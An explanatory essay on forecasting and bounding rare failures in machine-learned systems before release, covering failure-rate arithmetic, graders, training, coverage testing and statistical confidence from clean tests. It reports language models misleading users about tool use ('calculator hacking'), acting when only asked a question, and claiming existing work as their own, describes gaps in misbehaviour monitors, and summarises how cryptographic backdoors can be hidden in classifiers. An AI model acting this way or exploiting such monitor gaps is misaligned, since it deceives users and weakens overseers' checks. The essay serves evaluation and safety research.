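# Predicting rare failures in machine-learned systems before release, and deciding when the evidence is good enough

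## What counts as a rare surprising failure

OpenAI released GPT-5.1, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, with a fault that the company's safety tests did not track. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) later concluded in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that replaying older conversations through the new model would have exposed this "calculator hacking" before release.

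Predicting rare failures means finding them, or at least putting a limit on how often they will occur, before a system is released. The problem is older than chatbots, though it used to concern a different kind of software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports that engineers quantified the reliability of the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1990s.

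### Software without written rules

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. A braking controller, for example, contains a line that applies the brake when the distance ahead falls below some value, and a reviewer can find that line and challenge it. Learned software gets its behaviour from data. The developer starts with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training repeatedly runs examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average error.

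Training produces a file of numbers. No line in it means "this light is red" or "refuse this request", so an engineer usually has to run the system to find out what it will do in a given case. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), who work on robots that use learned image classifiers, note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that people often treat such systems as a black box and have no validated standards for them. Ashmore had already identified black-box software as a type whose reliability is particularly hard to quantify, because the tester does not know its internal state.

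A failure is an output or action that is unacceptable under a stated standard. In a case of calculator hacking, for example, the sum may be correct, and the behaviour is a failure only under a standard that forbids misleading the user about tools. Dong and colleagues describe a traffic-light classifier that can call a red light green or a green light red. Both are errors, but only the first is dangerous, so theSystem's failure rate is lower for safety than for reliability. A standard can also be wrong, and Ashmore points out that testing software against its requirements does not catch mistakes in the requirements themselves.

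### What a failure rate needs before it means anything

The failure rate is the probability of a failure per use, and it depends on the uses as much as on the software. Ashmore pictures an urn in which each ball is one possible input and the mix of balls matches what the software will meet in operation. That mix is the usage distribution, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Dong and colleagues put the same idea into a formula for classifiers:

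λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, Op(x) describes how likely x is to come next, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The integral is the total probability of the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask a medical chatbot are about drug doses, and it answers one in 1,000 of those dangerously but makes no other errors. Its failure rate is one in 100,000. If a hospital gives the same chatbot to its pharmacists, and half of their questions are about doses, the failure rate rises to one in 2,000 even though the model hasn't changed.

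OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, gives an example in its two results for harassment. On conversations built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, meaning 17.8% of its responses broke the policy. In a broad sample of real conversations, the estimate was about 0.056% of turns, some 300 times lower. Neither figure is wrong, but OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic.

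The preceding model's rate was 21.0% on the hard set, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) implies a rate of about 0.047% on representative traffic. The newer model therefore looks better on the hard set but slightly worse in ordinary use. The difference in ordinary use may well be an artefact, since the two estimates drew on different traffic and OpenAI called the method experimental. Still, changing the inputs alone can reverse the ranking of two models.

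A failure rate in "real use" depends on which uses are counted. The traffic that Williams and colleagues studied excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything that reaches the models through other companies' software. A rate measured on that traffic may not hold for the excluded uses.

The unit in which failures are counted can be just as misleading. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. For example, if a hypothetical model cuts its errors from 5% of claims to 4% but goes from ten claims per response to twelve, the share of responses with at least one error falls only from about 40% to about 39%, assuming errors are independent.

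In Ashmore's example, claiming a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence takes about 4.61 million tests without a failure. If each test is a single demand on the software, his test rig would finish in about four hours, since it ran 320 cases a second on one processor core for one control algorithm. If each test is an hour of operation, testing would take 4.61 million hours, or more than 500 years on one machine.

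What counts as a failure also depends on the grader, the person, rule or model that judges each output. Software engineers call it a test oracle. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hateful content, down from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policy permits such translations. Three months later, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" into one evaluation, on which GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000. OpenAI cautions in that card that readers should not compare scores across cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

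The estimates from real traffic also changed. The April card estimated about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, and the July card forecast 8.6 for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found no significant change in harassment between the two models when it ran both through the July method, so most of the drop probably comes from a change in how violations were measured.

The rarer a failure is, the more a grader's false positives distort its measured rate. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 outputs, and the grader catches every real case but also flags one harmless output in 10,000. In 100,000 outputs, it will flag about eleven, of which one is a real failure. Even though the grader is right 99.99% of the time, the measured rate is about eleven times the true rate.

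### What "surprising" can mean

A known kind of failure can still be surprising if it occurs at an unexpected rate. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI already listed calculator hacking as a known misbehaviour and had a grader for it. Williams and colleagues, forecasting without seeing the outcome, predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2 per 100,000. Evidence against this kind of surprise has to be quantitative. It requires a sample that resembles real use, a grader that stays fixed, and a comparison with what happens after release.

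A known kind of failure can also turn up in an unexpected place. People expect an image classifier to be wrong sometimes, but they don't expect it to label one picture correctly and then mislabel another that differs only by a tiny change in the pixels. Yet Dong and colleagues treat this lack of robustness as a notorious property of machine learning. The overall failure rate can match the forecast exactly while the failures are concentrated in a small part of the input space. Finding that part requires searching for it or sorting failures by situation. OpenAI sorted failures this way in coding sessions by its own staff. Some of the significant increases from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 involved the model taking action when the user had only asked a question, or acting as though existing work were its own. An average over all sessions would have shown a slight worsening, but not the situations in which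 it occurred.

The remaining kind of failure is one that nobody had listed, as was the case with calculator hacking when GPT-5.1 came out. No grader exists for it, so its measured rate is zero however common it is. Only open-ended inspection, in which a person or a program reads outputs without a fixed list of faults, can help find it. To estimate how well this works, OpenAI took a monitor that rates misbehaviour in coding sessions from 0 to 4, removed its description of one category at a time, and ran it again on sessions that people had already labelled. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4, so they may not read a session with an unlisted failure even when the monitor detects it.

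Williams and colleagues assess their own forecasts by asking whether their list missed any important kind of misbehaviour and, separately, whether the rates of the known kinds moved in the predicted direction and how close the predictions came. Their preregistered claim that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kinds of misbehaviour covers only behaviours at or above about 0.003% of traffic, or one in 33,000. They concede that calculator hacking, their one success at detecting something new, was relatively common, so detecting it is weak evidence of how well the audit would detect something rarer.

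### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A classifier usually gives the same answer to the same picture, but a language model's answer to the same question usually varies, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text and the software draws from them at random. A language model's failure can therefore be rare because few inputs can cause it, or because an input that can cause it seldom does.

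Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that an output sampled for a given input shows the unwanted behaviour. The share of sampled outputs that show the behaviour approaches this probability as the number of samples grows. They found many inputs with an elicitation probability above zero but below 1%, including attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model almost always refused. If the elicitation probability replaces Dong and colleagues' 0-or-1 indicator, the failure rate becomes the average elicitation probability over the usage distribution.

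Two systems can have the same average failure rate of one in a million but fail in very different ways. One always fails on one in a million inputs and never on the rest, while the other has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given input. A tester who samples ordinary uses at random cannot tell them apart by counting failures.

The two systems differ in almost every other respect. In the first, someone can find the bad input, reproduce the failure on demand, post the input on a forum and, with luck, repair the problem. In the second, no particular input causes the failure. When a user reports an incident and an engineer enters the same words, the answer is fine. Anyone who wants to produce the failure can eventually do so by retrying any input enough times.

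Jones and colleagues accordingly use separate measures. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and so picks out inputs that fail routinely. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of *n* inputs, each sampled once, produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the elicitation probability of one input. With a threshold of one half, the system made of uniformly tiny chances has a behaviour frequency of exactly zero. Its aggregate risk over a million uses is 63%. An evaluator who looked only for inputs that reliably break the model would report a clean result.

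### The arithmetic of scale

That 63% comes from a short calculation. If the failure rate is p, one use passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If uses are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of failures is simply n times p. For a failure rate of one in a million:

| Number of uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
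|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

Jones and colleagues estimate that a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. The top row of the table therefore roughly represents testing before release, and the bottom row represents the first day of use after it. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts, but will happen about 1,000 times a day if the model handles a billion queries a day.

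The chance of seeing a rare failure grows at most in proportion to the size of the test. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the formula, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of containing it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's plainer account of the same work, states that the company's experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times daily.

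Risk also compounds within a single task. Williams and colleagues note that a model working as an agent, operating software on a user's behalf, can make hundreds of calls to outside tools in one task. If a task involves 300 calls, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a damaging action, about three such tasks in 1,000 will include one.

The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that failures are independent. People copy prompts from each other, a news event sends thousands of users to the same topic, and an agent that hits an error may retry the same step all night. Such clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, n times p, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. But it lowers the chance of seeing at least one failure. More test runs will contain none, and those that contain any will tend to contain several, so a clean test is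 weaker evidence than the table suggests.

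## Why training leaves failures that are rare and hard to find

Developers train learned software to do well on average and then repair the failures they find. Both steps work well against common failures and poorly against rare ones. Testers also learn little from inspecting the inside of a trained network, because it lacks the separate parts they would check one at a time in conventional software.

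### Training lowers an average

Engineers call the error that training measures the loss, and training lowers its average over all the examples. An event affects that average in proportion to its probability times its loss. Suppose the average loss in ordinary use is 1, and a dangerous situation with a loss of 1,000 arises once in 10 million uses. It adds this much to the average:

10⁻⁷ × 1,000 = 0.0001

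That is 0.01%. A change to the weights that doubled the loss in the dangerous situation but lowered the ordinary loss by 0.0002 would count as an improvement.

A loss of 1,000 is far higher than a language model would usually get for one wrong prediction. Language models usually train on the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next piece of text. If a model gave the correct piece a one-in-a-million chance, its loss is about 14, whether the likely mistake is a misspelling or a lethal drug dose.

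This sum also assumes that the developer knows the true average, but training uses a sample. A set of 1 million examples will probably contain no case of a one-in-10-million situation. The situation then adds nothing to the training loss, however large its real loss is. A test set from the same source usually has the same gap. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that results on a random test set support only claims about aggregate performance on similar data.

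Large language models train on trillions of fragments of text, so their training data includes many one-in-10-million events. But a situation that arises only when the model is running someone's software may have no counterpart in existing text. Developers can add such cases by hand or give them extra weight, but only if they have thought of them.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A system may handle a situation well even if nothing like it appeared in training, because what the system learned elsewhere carries over. But training doesn't determine whether this will happen. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different systems that do equally well on held-out test data. They compare it to a set of equations with too few constraints. If all you know is that x + y = 10, then 5 and 5 fit as well as 1 and 9, but the two pairs give different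 values of x − y.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained systems while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training). The resulting systems had equivalent test scores but behaved differently on stress tests, which use specially designed inputs. Some of these tests compared performance across subgroups, some changed the data in a particular way, such as by adding noise to images, and some altered a single input to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't. The systems differed in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records.

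They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data contains a misleading pattern. In one case they cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any system trained well on those pictures would probably learn to use the ink, so testing one would give some warning about the others. With underspecification, systems trained in the same way fail differently. A developer who retrains a system therefore can't assume that the new one will behave like the old one in rare situations, even if every test score stays the same.

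The work dates from 2020 and mostly concerns systems built for one task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found a related effect within single language models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they had models attempt the same tasks many times and split the attempts at each task into a shorter and a longer half, by length of reasoning or number of actions. The two halves had about the same average score, but inconsistency between attempts accounted for much more of the error in the longer half, a difference that the average score did not show.

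### Repair removes the frequent failures first

Once people use a system, they run into its common failures quickly and report them. What survives is rare. The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams, who examined failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products and published his results in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint his figures, sorted by how long the software would run on average before a given fault caused a failure:

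| Average running time per failure | Share of faults | Share of failures users would meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two by dividing each class's share of faults by its running time, then scaling the results to add up to 100%. The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent contain 1.4% of the faults but cause 53.7% of the failures.

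The figures for the rarest classes must be estimates from the pooled use of many machines, since nobody watched a program for 5,000 years. Such faults still matter because if 5,000 customers run the software all year, on average one of them will hit a given 5,000-year fault every year. The evidence is old and limited. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Derek Jones (2020) calls the data set tiny, but adds that it is one of the few public ones to record how much people used the software. IBM had that information because it charged by machine usage.

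Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, give the mechanism in a few lines of mathematics. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ per hour, and engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives t hours of use is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is:

λ · e^(−λt)

After t hours, a fault with a high failure rate λ is almost certainly gone, and one with a very low rate adds little to the overall failure rate even if it remains. The contribution is largest, at 1/(e·t), when λ = 1/t (e is about 2.718). After 10,000 hours, a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours has almost no chance of surviving. One that causes a failure every 10,000 hours has a 37% chance, and one that causes a failure every 10 million hours is almost certainly still there.

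If the program began with N faults, its expected failure rate after t hours is therefore at most N/(e·t). With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, that bound allows a failure about every 272 hours. A program can be much less reliable than people would expect from its long record of use and repair.

The argument assumes that inputs keep arriving in the same proportions, that engineers fix a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. The last two assumptions fit learned software poorly. Engineers can't delete a fault from a file of weights, and usually have to train the system further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere. Cobb and Mills report that even in conventional software, Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts at repair. A language model's answers also vary, so several failures may occur before anyone finds the cause. Bishop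 and Bloomfield show that if each fault has to cause d failures before engineers correct it, the bound becomes d times as high.

They also consider an extreme case, a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults. Testing and repair don't improve such a program, because each correction removes a negligible part of the risk. A language model with a tiny chance of failing on every input would come close to this case.

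### No branches to cover

In conventional software, a tester can look for rare faults without waiting for users to hit them. A program has branches, where a condition determines which path it follows. Code that runs only on 29 February is rarely used, but a tester can read it and write an input that reaches it. Code coverage measures the share of lines or branches that a set of tests has run.

Cobb and Mills criticize coverage testing because it is as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one. They calculate from Adams's figures that a fix found by testing typical uses lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as much as a fix found by coverage testing. That is a good reason to prefer testing typical uses when all failures are about equally harmful. But when the rare failure is the catastrophic one, a tester needs an equal chance of finding rare and frequent faults, which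 coverage testing does not provide for learned software.

The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and nearly every input runs the same lines. A few images can cover almost all the code while testing very little of what the network has learned. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which describes a tool for finding errors in neural networks, therefore concludes that ordinary coverage methods don't carry over straightforwardly.

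Researchers proposed counting activated neurons instead. A neuron is a unit in the network that computes one number from the numbers passed to it, and it counts as activated when that number is high enough. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. *DeepXplore* (2017) compares the two measures on ten randomly chosen inputs per network and concludes that neuron coverage is a much better guide to how thorough a test is. Neuron coverage is certainly harder to maximize. A standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

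The measure was harder to satisfy, but that did not make it good at locating failures. In a conventional program, a branch separates cases that a programmer decided to treat differently, so running it shows which of those cases has been tested. A neuron may respond to many unrelated inputs, and the network's output depends on how all the neurons' values combine. A network of 1,000 neurons, each either on or off, has about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations, yet a few inputs might switch on every neuron at least once. A slightly altered picture can activate almost the same neurons as the original and still get a different label.

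Later measures divided each neuron's range of values into sections and checked whether the tests reached every section, or scored how much a test input differed from the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between such measures and a network's robustness. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still treats neuron activity as the proper basis for coverage.

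Testers cannot try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would answer fewer than 10¹⁴ in a century. Testers also cannot be sure that one input represents many others, because the system has no branches that show which inputs it treats alike.

### A trigger that no efficient test can find

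Someone who wants to hide a failure can make it even harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but hides a backdoor in it. Anyone with a secret key can then get an application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

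Their most general construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can forge one in a feasible amount of time. The company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If the small details of an application form a valid signature for the rest of it, the classifier reverses its answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. So if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient testing procedure can find such an input, even if the tester can choose inputs and compare the two classifiers' answers.

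That proof covers testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs. Someone who examined the program itself might notice the signature check. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no efficient procedure can tell a tampered network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. The attacker in this proof follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that involves recovering a hidden pattern from noisy data. For another, which has a single layer of hidden neurons, it assumes that a different problem is hard.

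The theorem rules out a universal test that finds every trigger in every network with a reasonable amount of computation. In the construction, an attacker chooses a secret key and builds the mechanism around it so that finding a trigger is as hard as breaking the cryptography. Ordinary training has no secret key and no attacker, so the proof doesn't show that accidental faults are very hard to find, though they may be.

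Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to doubt that learning from examples alone could hide a trigger so well. He studies backdoors that an attacker installs by adding labelled examples to the training data, some with the trigger and some without. If a model can learn the trigger condition from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training procedure to learn it too. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both attacker and defender could learn a trigger that depended on one secret position in the input. When the secret was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

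Kaneko assumes the defender has a supply of labelled triggers, and makes no claim about how to find the first one or detect that a backdoor exists. Finding the first example is the difficult part when a fault is accidental and nobody has seen it yet.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times and gets it wrong each time. It may choose the same wrong answer every time, or a different one on each attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, separates these possibilities with a standard formula:

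error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that remains after averaging over attempts, and variance is the part that comes from differences between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. Their tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now well behind the best available. Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones,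 though the researchers call the second trend noisy.

For the software repairs, any failure with a low elicitation probability will count as incoherent on this measure, whatever caused it. The researchers recorded which automated checks the model's code passed. If the code passes a single check with probability q, the average squared error is 1 − q, of which (1 − q)² is bias and q(1 − q) is variance. Dividing the variance by the average squared error gives an error-incoherence of q. A model that fails the check once in 100 attempts therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%.

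Critics objected to the name for related reasons. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is "incoherent", but it makes so few errors that it could still pursue a harmful goal competently. RobertM also argues that most of the experiments show that consistency stays the same or improves as models grow. A commenter who identified as one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety.

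The finding that longer reasoning comes with more scattered errors has held up better, though its cause is disputed. Harder questions call for more reasoning and might produce scattered errors anyway, so the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this comparison isn't enough. On many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. Whatever its cause, the correlation is useful for forecasting failures, because it means long tasks need more repeated trials than short ones.

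Systematic errors are easier to predict case by case than inconsistent ones, because they recur on the same input and testers can look for more on similar inputs. But if the input is rare, ordinary testing may never include it. Testers can estimate the elicitation probability of an inconsistent error by sampling repeatedly, but they can't predict which attempt will fail. Combining answers also helps when errors vary at random. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging over several o4-mini attempts reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

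### Failures regular enough to forecast

Rare failures may still be predictable. In Adams's data, the share of faults in the 5,000-year class was between 31.2% and 34.3% for all nine products, although they included an operating system, a database system and a programming-language product. Cobb and Mills call this uniformity remarkable. Someone who knew the pattern could have made a fair guess about at least the spread of failure rates in a tenth IBM product before any customer had used it.

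Bishop and Bloomfield's bound requires even less information, because it uses the number of faults but not their failure rates. They checked it against an experiment in which three versions of a program, treated as one, contained 31 distinct faults. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum the bound predicted. However, they used the number of faults known at the end of the experiment, and nobody knows how to count the faults in a neural network.

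A language model's average loss falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as the model grows, so developers can forecast the loss of a large model from smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues fitted separate curves to two kinds of error, bias and variance. In a simple artificial task, they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. A developer could use such curves to forecast which kind of error will dominate in a larger model.

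But these curves describe averages, and a one-in-10-million event barely affects an average. Forecasting rare failures requires a predictable pattern in the extremes. Jones and colleagues report such a pattern for language models, where the highest elicitation probability in a set of inputs tends to rise predictably as the set grows.

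## What a run of failure-free tests can show

A run of tests without failures puts a limit on how often a system fails, but it can't show that the system never fails. Suppose a system handles a million uses, drawn at random from real traffic, without failing. Its failure rate may be zero, but it may also be one in a million, since a system with that rate has a 37% chance of passing all million tests. A rate of one in 100,000 is much harder to believe, because a system with that rate would pass the whole million-use test only about once in 22,000 attempts.

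### The limit from a clean test

As before, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

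Any higher failure rate would make a failure-free run even less likely, so 3/n is the 95% confidence bound. Replacing 5% with 1% gives 4.6/n, the 99% bound. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, a tester therefore needs 3.0 million failure-free tests for 95% confidence or 4.6 million for 99%. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many tests, while lowering the claimed failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion takes 1,000 times as many.

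The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the particular system. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, each with a failure rate of exactly one in a million uses, and tests each one 3 million times. About five will finish without a failure. If the company releases only those five, every model it releases will have passed by luck.

A single failure raises the bound. The tester now looks for the failure rate at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%, and the answer is about 4.74/n. The same calculation works for larger counts:

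| Failures seen | 95% bound | Tests to claim one in a million at 95% | Tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 7.8 million | 10.0 million |

The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance. Someone who plans 3.0 million tests, sees one failure and extends the total to 4.7 million gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a failure rate of one in a million would pass at one stage or the other 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92% rather than 95%.

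A system can also fail the test when its true failure rate is below the limit. If the rate is half the limit, the system has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3.0 million uses. The rate must be a tenth of the limit for the system to have a 74% chance of finishing without a failure.

### Rates too low to test

Regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in civil airliners. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show such a rate by testing. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average. At a limit of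 one failure per billion hours, a single copy would also take about 114,000 years on average to fail, and a failure-free test that gives 95% confidence would take three times as long.

Systems that receive inputs rarely take less time to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. A system that handles one input an hour needs 32 years, and one that handles one a day needs 1.3. A chatbot is closer to the systems with infrequent inputs, since each conversation is a separate use and many can run at once. Running three million test conversations is a large but feasible job. Three billion would equal three days' traffic for a service that answers a billion queries a day, and every conversation would also need grading.

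Testers can use redundancy to calculate a very low failure rate from rates they can measure, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each fails once in a million executions and their failures are independent, the voted system fails about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Two language models trained on much the same text may well do so too, which matters when a developer uses one to check the other.

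Proving that a particular set of programs fails independently would take as long as directly testing the system that votes on their outputs. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A tester could run them for 100 years, probably see no shared failure, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

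Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked a question closer to what a user wants to know, namely how long a clean record is likely to last. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a set of beliefs about the failure rate, called a prior, and revises them in the light of the evidence. Suppose the tester has no idea what the failure rate is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of n clean uses, averaged over all those values, is

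∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

and the chance of 2n clean uses is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system with n clean uses behind it will survive n more:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

If a tester starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees 1,000 failure-free uses, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free is 50.02%. Littlewood and Strigini worked in hours instead of uses and got exactly one half, so such a tester would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion. The odds are much worse when the period ahead is longer than the test. After 3 million failure-free tests, the chance of no failures in the next billion uses is about 0.3%.

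They don't claim that such reliable systems cannot exist. The Bell telephone network's switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for that came from many switches in use, and nobody had it when the first one went into service.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organization RAND, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. Given the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Fleets have since grown, and Waymo's cars covered 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix alone in 2024, according to company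 figures cited by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if its death rate matched that of human drivers. Less serious events need far fewer test miles because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet does no worse would take about 4 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

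### What prior belief can add

A tester usually knows something about a system before testing it. During the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant, the software-based protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), some of the reasoning seems to have been that people were reasonably confident in one in 10,000, so they could safely treat one in 1,000 as true.

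Bishop and colleagues tested that reasoning by looking for the worst case it allows. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is below one in 100,000 but won't say anything about the other 1%. In the worst case, that 1% belongs to a system that always fails. If y is the claimed limit and x is the doubt, the chance of failure on the next use can be as high as:

x + y − xy

With the expert's figures, this comes to about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the expert's doubt, so the claim of one in 100,000 barely affects the total. To claim one in 1,000 on this basis, an expert has to be more than 99.9% sure of a figure lower than one in 1,000.

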